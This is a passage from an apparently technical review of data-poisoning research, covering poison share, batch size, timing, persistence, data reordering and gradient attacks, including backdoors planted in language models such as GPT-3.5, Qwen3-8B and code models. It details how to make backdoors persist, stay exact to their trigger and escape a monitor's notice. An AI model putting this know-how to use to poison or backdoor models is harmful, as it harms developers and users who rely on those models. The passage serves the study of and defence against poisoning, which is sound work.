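where ℓᵢ is the hinge loss, which is zero once an example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Until then, a poisoned example of length r pulls the parameters along its own direction with strength Cr. If the alignment between the clean examples and that direction is at most τ in size, N clean examples can pull back with a strength of at most CNτR. The classifier is certain to fit the poisoned example when

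r(r − NτR) > 1/C

With R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the example must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one for N = 1,000, and about 1,000 times as long for N = 10,000. The attacker still needs only one example, but its length must grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. If τ is zero, a length just above 1/√C is enough at any N. The theorem therefore covers both hypotheses, and which one holds depends on the clean data's use of the poisoned direction.

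The lengths for τ above zero are worst-case guarantees, and Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter examples succeeded on real datasets. But image files limit pixel brightness, and an example far longer than the rest would be easy to notice, though their analysis does not cover detection. The trigger added to the input at test time is a multiple of the poisoned example, so it can also be very large.

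The length required in an unused direction stays constant partly because the formula sums the examples' losses, so each keeps the same weight C as the dataset grows. Many training programs instead average the losses and apply a fixed weight decay, which is equivalent to making C proportional to 1/N. The required length then grows as √N if training reaches the minimum, so more data can dilute the poison even when no clean example opposes it.

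A model by Halder and colleagues shows another way in which both the share and the amount of poisoned data can matter. In this model, each training example informs just one of many features. When there are about as many examples as features, most features receive no poison and a few receive a single poisoned example. Adding clean data does not change the average number of poisoned examples per feature, which is their total divided by the number of features, but it gives each feature more correct examples to counter the poison. When examples far outnumber features, every feature receives many of both kinds, the random differences average out, and the overall share of poisoned data determines the balance between poisoned and clean examples in each feature.

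### A single target without a trigger

Most of the evidence that success requires a near-constant amount of poisoned data, regardless of dataset size, comes from backdoor attacks. It applies only partly to attacks on a single target without a trigger, because more clean data can include more examples that directly counteract the poison.

In the worst case for the attacker, the model cannot distinguish the target from n clean examples with the correct label. If the attacker plants P copies of the target with the adversarial label, the loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of P/(P + n), so the attack works only if P is greater than n. If one in 10,000 clean examples is indistinguishable from the target, the attacker needs more than 5 copies for 50,000 clean examples and more than 500 for 5 million. The threshold is the same share of the data in both cases, as the share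 hypothesis predicts.

A large network can usually tell similar images apart, and may fit both the clean examples and the mislabelled target. The amount of poisoned data needed could then grow much more slowly than the dataset. A clean-label attacker is more constrained, because the poisoned examples can lose their influence on the model during training.

Carlini and Terzis provide the closest test. They planted copies of an untriggered target picture with captions for the wrong class. Three copies among 3 million pairs made the model give the adversarial label in 40% of trials, and 15 copies among 15 million did so in 20%. Neither the amount nor the share alone would predict this drop, because the amount rose while the share stayed at one in a million. The comparison is loose because the pictures came from two different collections, and Carlini and Terzis concluded that the larger dataset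 was not much harder to poison. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough as the dataset grows. The attack also relied on false captions, which a clean-label attacker cannot use.

There is even less evidence on clean-label attacks. Gradient matching became less reliable when Geiping and colleagues randomly discarded most of a poisoned ImageNet dataset, which reduced the amount of poisoned data but left its share about the same. This suggests that the amount matters, but five runs are too few to estimate how much.

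The poisoned share of a class may matter more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues also includes TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. The attacker could poison 250 images, half as many as on CIFAR-10 and a quarter of the share of the dataset. Yet gradient matching succeeded in 32% of trials on TinyImageNet and 26% on CIFAR-10, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% and 2%. The 250 images were half of one TinyImageNet class, compared with a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10. But the attacker knew the victim's architecture in every TinyImageNet trial and in only some of the CIFAR-10 trials, which could account for much of the difference.

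A cleaner experiment would keep one set of clean-label poisoned images fixed and add clean images to the training set, either from the target's true class or, in equal number, from unrelated classes. If clean data weakens the attack by directly counteracting the poisoned images, adding images from the target's true class should weaken it more.

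## Does it matter how the poisoned examples are spread over the minibatches?

How the poisoned examples are spread over the minibatches can matter, because gradients change as the model learns and Adam rescales them. The spread doesn't change the total weight of the poisoned examples in one epoch, which is always P/B. If every example's gradient stayed constant, the poison's total effect under plain SGD would be the learning rate times P/B times the average poisoned gradient, regardless of the poisoned examples' spacing or order.

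### Batch size

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested three language models that describe what Java code does. They inserted a trigger, either a line of code that never runs or a comment, into some training functions and replaced those functions' descriptions with a fixed sentence. The models trained for ten epochs on 10,000 examples. With 10 examples poisoned (0.1%), the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32.

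Wang and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because a poisoned example has a training step to itself at a batch size of 1 but shares the step with clean examples at 32. But the larger batch size also reduced the amount of training. Over the whole run, the P/B sum fell from 100 to about 3, and the number of updates fell from 100,000 to about 3,130. They don't mention adjusting the learning rate to the batch size, and they list the learning rate among the factors they did not test. Under plain SGD with a fixed learning rate, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 cuts the effect of every example, clean or poisoned, to about a thirty-second of what it was.

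PLBART, one of the models, had clearly trained too little at the larger batch size. It scored 2.7 for agreement with human-written descriptions, compared with 18.3 for a model trained on clean data at a batch size of 1. The other two models still scored above 17, down from about 19. The backdoor must have largely failed in those two as well, because its success rate averaged below 5% over all three models and so below 7.5% over those two. The backdoor therefore needed more training than the ordinary task did, as one might expect when only 10 examples demonstrate it.

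A fairer comparison would multiply the learning rate by 32 along with the batch size. If the steps were still small enough for the first-order approximation to hold, plain SGD would then give each example the same total effect at both batch sizes. If the backdoor still failed, sharing a minibatch would be the cause.

Adam needs a smaller learning-rate correction. It divides by the typical size of recent gradients. When random variation dominates that size, the divisor shrinks as 1/√B, so each step moves √B times as far along the average gradient as it would with a batch size of 1. An epoch has B times fewer steps, so the total movement falls only as 1/√B. For B = 32, multiplying the learning rate by √32, or about 5.7, would restore it.

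Souly and colleagues showed how much the learning rate alone can matter. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 1, so no poisoned example shared a step with another example. Raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. If success depended only on the learning rate times P/B, the number would have fallen to about 6, so that product is a rough guide even here.

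The same problem affects a result in *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which concerns federated learning, where several devices compute updates for one shared model. Poisoning did more damage as the batch size on each device fell from 200 to 10, but the number of training rounds also rose from 75 to 1,500. The paper attributes the extra damage to less dilution, although half of each malicious device's minibatch was poisoned at every size, so the weight of the poisoned examples stayed the same.

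In one case, larger minibatches made the poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained another copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. They suggest that the ordinary lists separate the name from the task. Because only the lists for Michael came from the German-speaking copy, the model would then associate German with the name.

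They then varied the batch size with 500 poisoned lists, 100,000 clean ones and ten epochs of training:

| Batch size | P/B sum over the whole run | Average number of poisoned examples per minibatch | Runs with any German answers | Highest rate in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 313 | 0.08 | none of 3 | 0% |
| 32 | 156 | 0.16 | none of 3 | 0% |
| 64 | 78 | 0.32 | none of 3 | 0% |
| 128 | 39 | 0.64 | 1 of 3 | 30% |
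| 256 | 20 | 1.27 | all 3 | 24% |

The P/B sum predicts the opposite, since it was 16 times as large at a batch size of 16 as at 256. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the attack starts to work at around one poisoned example per minibatch. This cannot be a general threshold, because with 1,500 poisoned lists the attack worked at an average of 0.48 per minibatch. The optimiser may be involved, because in a related experiment on another model the effect disappeared when they replaced AdamW, a variant of Adam, with plain SGD. Their mathematical model of the effect does not cover batch size.

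Batch size can therefore change the result in either direction. The code experiment provides little evidence about dilution because it also changed the amount of training, and the number-list experiment used an unusually faint kind of poison.

### Many poisoned examples in one minibatch

Souly and colleagues varied the spread in their language-switching experiment on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from halfway through the model's original run, with minibatches of 1,024 examples. They inserted a poisoned minibatch at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and 10%, 25% or 50% of its examples (about 102, 256 or 512) were poisoned.

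At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the poisoned minibatches came at every step or every fifth. Density mattered more than spacing. When each poisoned minibatch contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate, though slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, but they did not test this. When they used minibatches made entirely of poison, four steps were enough, whether the model had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean minibatches.

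Poisoned examples in the same minibatch can be partly redundant because training computes all their gradients at the same parameters. If 102 examples all push the model towards German after the trigger, their average gradient already has a well-defined direction, with a random error about 10% of a single example's. Using 512 examples reduces the error to about 4%, but the additional examples mostly repeat the same push. If they came in later minibatches, training would compute their gradients after the model had changed, so examples the model had learned would contribute little and those it still got wrong would contribute more.

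Repeating poisoned examples within a minibatch does not by itself waste them under plain SGD, because giving them more weight in the gradient also makes the step longer. To first order, ten poisoned examples in one step move the parameters as far as one in each of ten steps. Any difference comes from how the gradient changes as the parameters move.

Suppose a backdoor depends on two numbers: u, how strongly the model detects the trigger, and v, how strongly that detection affects the answer. The backdoor's strength is uv, so the gradient for each number is proportional to the other. If u and v start out small and equal, one poisoned example multiplies both by 1 + s, where s is small and depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Ten examples then have these effects:

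- in one step, they multiply u and v by 1 + 10s;
- in ten separate steps, they multiply u and v by (1 + s)¹⁰.

With s = 0.1, the factor is 2 for ten poisoned examples in one step and 2.59 for ten in separate steps. Separate steps work better because each one strengthens the backdoor, which makes the next poisoned gradient larger. The advantage can reverse later in training. Once the model has nearly learned the backdoor, each step shrinks the next poisoned gradient, so ten examples in one step move the parameters further than ten in separate steps, though they may overshoot.

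Adam may also explain the result, since this model's original training used it. On a parameter where poison supplies most of the gradient, Adam removes much of the effect of the gradient's size, so a minibatch with five times as many poisoned examples produces a step of nearly the same size. The number of poisoned steps would then matter more than the number of poisoned examples, which is roughly what Souly and colleagues found. Repeating the experiment with plain SGD would help separate the two explanations.

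Crowding is unlikely to weaken an ordinary attack much. Souly and colleagues saw this weakening only when minibatches contained many poisoned examples. They do not expect that in realistic attacks, and it would be rare even in the CIFAR-10 case.

### Poison early, late or throughout training

An attacker who can only plant data usually cannot choose when training will use it. But developers train in stages, so poisoned examples from one source may be concentrated in one part of the run.

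Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the poisoned examples shuffled through the data, all at the beginning, or all at the end. Shuffling worked best. Putting the poison at the end worked about as well if there were roughly 100 or more poisoned examples. Putting it at the beginning mostly failed because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor.

In one exception to this pattern, twenty poisoned examples could be enough to implant the backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. Poisoning at the end also took fewer examples when less clean fine-tuning came before it. Souly and colleagues suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn, but have no good explanation for why.

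The effect of timing also depends on the learning rate. Lowering the rate steadily during fine-tuning made poisoned examples at the end much less effective, while shuffled ones worked about as well as before. The first-order sum predicts this because it multiplies each gradient by the learning rate at that step. If the rate falls linearly to zero, its average over the last tenth of training is 5% of the initial rate.

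### How long the effect lasts

Further training on clean data can remove a backdoor. In the Llama experiment, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. It fell more slowly when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model. After five fully poisoned minibatches near the end of pretraining, the success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took many more steps than the last.

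Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated it, but a little clean training largely stopped this. An attacker may therefore benefit from some clean training after poisoning, since a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger is harder to discover.

The density and spacing of the poisoned examples affected how quickly the backdoor faded during clean training. Souly and colleagues compared three combinations of density and spacing, and in all three, the backdoor worked almost every time before clean training began. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They drew no general conclusion from so few cases.

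Clean data that directly opposes the backdoor removes it much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text weakens the backdoor much less because it rarely contains the trigger or discourages answers in German.

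Other backdoors have lasted longer. Hu and colleagues found that their agent backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. That training probably included little that contradicted the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a backdoor optimised to last. Reversing the order of the later clean fine-tuning stages made no significant difference to its success.

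### Preparing a model for a damaging step

An attacker with access to a model during training can make the order part of the attack. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied models that keep learning from a live stream of data. Their attacker spends many steps preparing the model so that one later minibatch, the trigger batch, will suddenly ruin its accuracy. (This has nothing to do with a backdoor trigger, which appears in the input to a finished model.)

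Let V be the loss on a set of validation images and S the loss on the trigger batch. To first order, training on the trigger batch changes V by −ηD, where

D = ∇V · ∇S

Normally D is positive, so the step improves the model. An ordinary attacker would alter the trigger batch to make D negative. The accumulative attacker also alters earlier minibatches so that they move the parameters to a place where D is negative. At each earlier step, the attacker changes the incoming images so that their gradient aligns with

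∇L + c∇D

where L is the loss on the unaltered minibatch and c sets the balance between the two parts. The ∇L part keeps the model accurate, so that a monitor sees nothing unusual, while the ∇D part lowers D a little at each step.

In their best-known result, 1,000 preparatory steps left a ResNet-18 with 82.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one step on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%. This was a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the gradients directly. Altering only images did much less damage. With a cap of 16 on changes to each pixel, a poisoned minibatch without preparation reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. After the preparatory phase, a poisoned trigger batch reduced it by about 9 points. Raising the optimiser's momentum during preparation increased the drop to 11 points, but the attacker would then need control of the training settings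 too.

Even in the image-only version, the attacker must read the current parameters before each step, alter the incoming images before the model trains on them, and know which minibatch will be the trigger batch. In the main experiments, the attacker altered every image during the preparatory phase. When Pang and colleagues let the attacker alter only a tenth of the images, the final step still caused a drop of about 6 points.

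### Reordering clean data

An attacker can also damage a model without altering any data, by controlling the order in which it trains on them. Suppose minibatches A and B have gradients g_A and g_B at the current parameters, and matrices of second derivatives H_A and H_B. To second order, training on A and then B changes the parameters by

−η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Reversing the order changes the last term to η²H_A g_B. The first-order part stays the same, but each step changes the gradient used in the next, and that change depends on which minibatch came first.

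Swapping two minibatches has a tiny effect, but an epoch contains many pairs of minibatches. LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that the effects mostly cancel under random shuffling but can add up under a consistent order. In an experiment on modular arithmetic, two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy in fewer than 700 epochs. When the same examples were put in a new random order each epoch, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Another order prevented learning altogether. Such large differences may be peculiar to this task, which has an unusually regular mathematical structure.

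In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) attacked training by reordering the data. Their attacker controls the software or storage that supplies the training data but does not need to see the model. The attacker trains a surrogate on the same data, ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and passes them to the victim in a harmful order.

Changing only the order of whole minibatches reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and had almost no effect on a set of news articles. Moving individual images between minibatches did much more damage. The CIFAR-10 models reached their best accuracy, 26% to 31%, in the first epoch, before the reordering began, and later fell to about the level of random guessing. Sorting images by loss puts similar ones together, so a minibatch's gradient is no longer a good estimate of the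 full gradient.

An attack can lower accuracy long after it ends. In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues interfered only in the tenth epoch and shuffled the data normally afterwards. When every minibatch in that epoch contained images from a single class, accuracy remained lower for more than 90 epochs. A different attack, described in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), reordered only a short stretch of the training data for a classifier of handwritten digits and caused a modest loss of accuracy over the first few epochs.

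Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images. The attacker computes the gradient that images with a trigger would produce, then looks for a minibatch of ordinary images with a similar gradient. This goes beyond reordering, because some images appear repeatedly and others not at all. The attacker matches gradients by choosing among existing images instead of altering their pixels.

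They tested this on a network that had already trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. With a flag-like trigger covering the whole image, an attacker who could see the model succeeded 91% of the time at a batch size of 32 and 69% at 128, while an attacker using a surrogate succeeded 49% to 68% of the time. The results varied widely between target classes. A trigger made of nine white lines was much less effective, succeeding 22% to 34% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 16% to 18% with a surrogate. Without any attack, the rate was about 10%.

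## Which models can poisoned data reach, and which are out of reach?

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate comes to rest only where the gradient of the whole training loss is zero. If some of the data are poisoned, the clean and poisoned parts of that gradient must cancel at the final parameters θ:

(1 − λ) G_c(θ) + λ G_p(θ) = 0

Here G_c and G_p are the average gradients over all the clean and all the poisoned examples, both computed at θ. Lu and colleagues use this condition to work backwards. They pick a damaged model first, compute the clean gradient there, and look for poisoned examples that would cancel it. If r = λ/(1 − λ) is the number of poisoned examples per clean one, the poison must satisfy

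G_p(θ) = −G_c(θ)/r

The poison has to cancel the clean gradient only at the final model. Along the way, training can go anywhere.

### The gradients that data can produce

G_p has to be the average gradient of actual examples, so an attacker can't choose it freely. If we plot the gradient at θ of every example the attacker could plant, the possible averages fill the smallest convex region that contains all these points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Poison can make θ a resting point exactly when −G_c(θ)/r lies in this region.

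Increasing the poisoned share never makes a reachable model unreachable, because the attacker can fill the extra places with copies of clean examples. But if the region does not contain zero, training cannot come to rest at θ on any set of permitted examples, even an entirely poisoned one. An attacker usually has many acceptable models and needs to reach only one.

### Why least squares gives way to any share

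Least-squares regression predicts a number, and its loss for an input x with label y is ½(θ · x − y)². The gradient is (θ · x − y)x, which is the prediction error times the input. An attacker who can choose any x and y can produce any gradient v with one example by setting x = v and y = θ · v − 1, which makes the prediction error 1 and the gradient v. The possible gradients fill the whole space, so the attacker can reach every model with any poisoned share above zero.

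The smaller the share of poisoned data, the more extreme the poisoned examples must be. Suppose that every clean example has x = 1 and y = 2, so that clean training gives θ = 2, and that the attacker wants θ = −2. The clean gradient at −2 is −4. To cancel this with a poisoned share of 1%, the poisoned gradient must be 99 × 4 = 396, which requires examples with x = 1 and y = −398. With a share of 0.1%, y must be −3,998. In a two-dimensional test, Lu and colleagues reached their chosen model at every share they tried, but smaller shares required poisoned points further from the clean data.

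Limiting the values the data can take therefore limits the attacker's influence again. If the victim accepts only labels between −10 and 10, and x is still 1, an attacker who poisons 1% of the data can lower θ only from 2 to 1.88.

### Why logistic regression has a threshold

In logistic regression, the loss flattens out for examples that the model already classifies correctly. Let t = yθ · x, which is positive when the model agrees with the label and grows with its confidence. The dot product of θ with the example's gradient is

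θ · ∇ℓ = −t/(1 + eᵗ)

If this is negative, a small training step on the example makes θ longer and the model more confident. If it is positive, the step makes θ shorter. A misclassified example can pull θ inwards with unlimited strength, because t can be as negative as the attacker likes. A correctly classified example pulls θ outwards with strength t/(1 + eᵗ), which is at most about 0.2785. This maximum occurs at t ≈ 1.28, where 1 + eᵗ = teᵗ.

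Now let q = θ · G_c(θ). For a model that gets much of the clean data wrong, q is usually positive, so the clean data pull θ inwards and the poison has to pull it outwards. Taking the dot product of the cancellation condition with θ gives

(1 − λ)q + λ θ · G_p(θ) = 0

Since θ · G_p cannot be lower than −0.2785, the two terms can cancel only if

r ≥ q/0.2785

If q is 0.0139, r must be at least 0.05, so the attacker needs about 5 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, or 4.8% of the training data. With fewer, training cannot converge to that model, however extreme the poisoned examples are.

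If the attacker can use any input and q is positive, reaching the threshold is also enough. The attacker can add copies of one example whose input points in the direction of G_c and whose t is 1.28. The gradient from these copies points opposite to the clean gradient, and at the threshold the two cancel exactly.

The threshold applies to one setting of the parameters, and other settings can give the same predictions. Halving θ changes no predictions but makes the model less confident, which usually lowers q. When Lu and colleagues halved the parameters of their chosen model for handwritten digits, the calculated threshold fell from 115 poisoned images per 100 clean ones to 54. An attack with 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones then lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points instead of 23.

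As θ approaches zero, so does q, and the threshold disappears. The obstacle is then the length of the poisoned inputs. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is never longer than its input, so if no input may be longer than R, cancellation also requires r ≥ ‖G_c(θ)‖/R.

An attacker with a single target may face no threshold. If a model classifies every clean example correctly, t is positive for all of them and q is negative. Unrestricted poison can then reach the model at any poison share above zero, even if the model gives the target the adversarial label. The parameters (1, −2) in the two-parameter worked example are such a model, since they classify both clean points correctly and misclassify the target. A clean-label attacker can use fewer gradients, so such a model may still be out of reach.

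Whether a model can be reached also depends on the loss. Lu and colleagues describe a smooth loss that is exactly zero for every correctly classified example. Those examples then have no effect on θ, and misclassified ones can only pull it inwards. If the attacker's model misclassifies even one clean example, nothing can balance the inward pull, so the model is unreachable at any poisoned share below 100%. They add that this loss may not be sensible in practice.

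### How well the threshold predicts attacks

To test the theory, Lu and colleagues built an attack called gradient canceling. It starts with randomly chosen clean examples and adjusts their inputs, but not their labels, to minimise the length of G_c + rG_p at the chosen model. On a simple set of 200 points that logistic regression normally classifies perfectly, the attack reduced accuracy to zero once r reached the threshold.

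A different attack, by Suya and colleagues, adds poisoned examples until the trained model is close to a chosen one. Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds for three of its chosen models, which distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s with error rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The thresholds were 7.0, 17.1 and 31.2 poisoned images per 100 clean images. The attack had needed slightly fewer (5.8, 16.2 and 30.0) because it only had to get close to each model.

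For larger problems, Lu and colleagues created damaged models by directly altering a trained model's parameters, then tried to produce the same models with poisoned data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and data | Threshold (poisoned images per 100 clean) | Loss in the chosen model | Loss with 3 per 100 | Loss with 10 per 100 | Loss with 100 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
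| Logistic regression, digits | 115 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 98 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 129 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 108 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

Most of the damage occurs far below the threshold. Ten poisoned images per 100 clean ones lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 64 points, although the calculated threshold for reaching the chosen model was 115. Part of the gap arises because these thresholds come from the two-class formula. The limit that Lu and colleagues proved for ten classes is about a quarter as high, at 29 per 100, but that is still well above 10. Training could not settle at the chosen model, so it settled at another one that was nearly as bad. Showing that one damaged model is out of reach therefore doesn't prove that the data are safe.

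Gradient canceling did more damage than gradient matching, which Lu and colleagues adapted to the same purpose. With 3 poisoned images per 100 on CIFAR-10, gradient matching lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6 points. Gradient matching aligns the directions of two gradients, whereas cancellation also depends on their lengths.

Some of the poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned digits to the range of the clean images, the accuracy loss with 10 poisoned images per 100 fell from 64 to 27 points for logistic regression and from 20 to 12.5 points for the convolutional network.

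### What a zero gradient does not guarantee in a deep network

The loss of a logistic regression is bowl-shaped, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate finds it from any starting point. In a deep network, a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum, and gradient descent may not reach a given minimum from every starting point.

A network with two parameters, u and v, and the loss ½(uv − 1)² satisfies the cancellation condition at u = v = 0, because both derivatives are zero there. But that point is a saddle, and training from almost any other starting point ends where uv = 1. Even if the chosen model is a true minimum, a network usually has many others, and training may find one of those instead.

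Minibatches complicate the picture further, because the two parts cancel only on average. Take the CIFAR-10 case with a poisoned share of 1% and minibatches of 128, and suppose for simplicity that the clean gradient is the same in every minibatch. At the chosen model, the poisoned gradient is then 99 times as long as the clean one and points the opposite way. The minibatch gradient is

(1 − 100k/128) G_c

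With no poisoned images in a mini-batch (k = 0), the step follows the full clean gradient away from the chosen model. With one poisoned image, the step is 22% as large in the same direction, and with two it is 56% as large in the opposite direction. The parameters keep moving around the chosen model and stay close to it only if the learning rate is small and the loss curves upwards in every direction.

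For neural networks, the logistic threshold is only a minimum requirement, because Lu and colleagues derive it from the final layer and the gradients in all the earlier layers have to cancel too. An attack can also succeed without reaching the chosen parameters. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function the network computes.

### Steering training step by step

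An attacker who can change the poison during training doesn't have to rely on where training happens to settle. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation for groups, such as gig workers, who coordinate changes to their own data. It describes the group as having legitimate interests that differ from the company's, but the mathematics is the same as for poisoning.

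Suppose that the group holds a share λ of the data and wants the model to reach parameters θ*. At each step it observes the current parameters θ and supplies data whose average gradient is

−((1 − λ)/λ) G_c(θ) + ξ(θ − θ*)

Hardt and colleagues call this a gradient-redirecting distribution. The first term cancels the clean gradient. The second, in which ξ is a positive number, does the steering. When training averages this gradient with the clean one, only λξ(θ − θ*) remains, and a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to θ* by 1 − ηλξ. If ξ never falls below ξ_min, then after T steps

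‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ηλξ_min)ᵀ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

With η = 0.1, λ = 1% and ξ = 10, each step removes 1% of the remaining distance to θ*, and 500 steps remove more than 99% of the initial distance. This works for any loss shape, because the group replaces its gradient with one that always points at θ*.

In this formula a small share seems only to slow the group down because the theorem assumes that the group can always find data with the required gradient. If no permitted example has a gradient more than 20 times as long as the clean one, a group with less than 1/21 of the data, or 4.8%, can't cancel the clean data's contribution, let alone steer the model. Hardt and colleagues therefore conclude that a group can reach θ* if the path from the starting model passes only through places where the clean gradient is small. Solanki and colleagues extend the analysis to differentially private training, which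 weakens the group's control.

The strategy also requires new data at every step. Hardt and colleagues compare this to federated learning, where participants see the current model before they respond. However, someone who plants images in a public dataset has to choose them all before training begins.

The paper's experiments used fixed changes and a simpler goal. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 25,000 résumés to predict freelancers' skills. The group inserted a rare character into its résumés so that the model would associate the character with a chosen skill. When the group could also change the skill labels, fewer than 125 résumés (0.5%) were enough. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen skill, which amounted to 1% to 5% of the dataset. The model then included that skill among its predictions but did not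 consistently rank it first. These results show that small groups can plant a backdoor, but they do not test the steering theorem.

A follow-up, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), found that a group's influence depends on its absolute size as well as its share, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

### Can data do everything that a malicious gradient can?

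Some attackers can skip the data and send gradients directly. In distributed training, several computers called workers each compute a gradient on part of the data, and a central server averages the results. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that one malicious worker can then control every step. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

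A malicious worker can make the average of n gradients equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the other gradients. For example, if three honest workers send 1, 2 and 3 and the attacker wants an average of −5, the attacker sends 4 × (−5) − 6 = −26. Adding honest workers does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger gradient. The attacker must know the other gradients or estimate them well.

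Planted data are more limited because every poisoned gradient has to come from an actual example, but for some models this restriction doesn't change where training can end up. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved this for personalised federated learning in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. In this setting, each user trains a local model on their own data, with a penalty on its distance from a shared global model.

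The theorem covers convex losses, a constant learning rate and gradient attacks that converge to a constant gradient. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough honest data gets the local model they prefer, which holds for linear and logistic regression. Under these conditions, if a malicious user can bring the global model to some θ* by sending gradients, they can also bring it as close to θ* as they like by supplying data, and vice versa.

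The proof converts one attack into the other in two steps. First, the attacker finds a fixed local model whose pull on the global model equals the gradient that the attack converges to. If the penalty is the squared distance, the pull grows with the distance, so a local model far enough beyond θ* can balance any number of honest users. Second, the attacker labels a large dataset according to that local model, and ordinary training on the dataset recreates that model.

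The theorem is consistent with the logistic threshold because it doesn't limit how many examples the attacker supplies. The poisoned examples also act through the attacker's local model, whose pull on the global model is unbounded when the penalty is the squared distance between the two models. When the penalty is the unsquared distance, each user's pull is bounded. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a gradient attack that worked under the squared penalty failed under the unsquared one.

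For linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but the magnitude of its input grows in proportion to the number of users N, and its label grows as N², so the example would be easy to notice. The attacker can use inputs of ordinary size instead, but then needs a number of examples proportional to N².

For digit classification, Farhadkhani and colleagues found a more efficient method. They generated random images close to the boundaries between classes, where each label carries the most information about the model, and labelled them with the attacker's local model. The method does not require the images to look like digits. They wanted the global model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. They report an effective attack with 2,000 such images against 60,000 honestly labelled ones.

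The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because different parameters can compute the same function, so honest data don't determine a single set of parameters for training to recover. The result does apply to a final layer trained on a fixed feature extractor, if the attacker can create inputs with any desired features.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested how effective a gradient attack remains after this conversion in a deep network. To make the comparison fair, they let the data poisoner see the parameters and respond at every step, as a malicious worker can. Neither attacker sees the clean images in the minibatch, so both estimate the clean gradient from a separate set of similar images.

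At each step, the attacker computes a malicious gradient, then searches for images that would produce it. The search adjusts the images' pixels to bring their gradient as close as possible to the malicious one, and clips the pixel values to the valid range. Researchers also use this kind of search, called gradient inversion, to recover private training images. In that case a solution exists because a real image produced the gradient, but there may be no images that produce the malicious gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, whereas the main test network has 1.6 million parameters, so most gradients don't correspond to any image.

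Bouaziz and colleagues tried three kinds of malicious gradient:

- Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient, so that each step raises the loss.
- The orthogonal attack makes the average gradient perpendicular to the clean one, so that training stalls.
- "Little is enough", an existing attack on distributed training, sends ḡ − zσ, where ḡ is the average clean gradient, σ lists how much each entry varies between clean examples, and z sets the size of the shift.

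Gradient ascent, the orthogonal attack and "little is enough" all ruined the network at a poisoned weight of 1% when sent directly as gradients. They were much less effective as images. Under plain SGD at the same weight, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most, probably because valid images can't produce a gradient large enough to cancel or reverse the clean one. "Little is enough" caused the collapse in three of four SGD runs.

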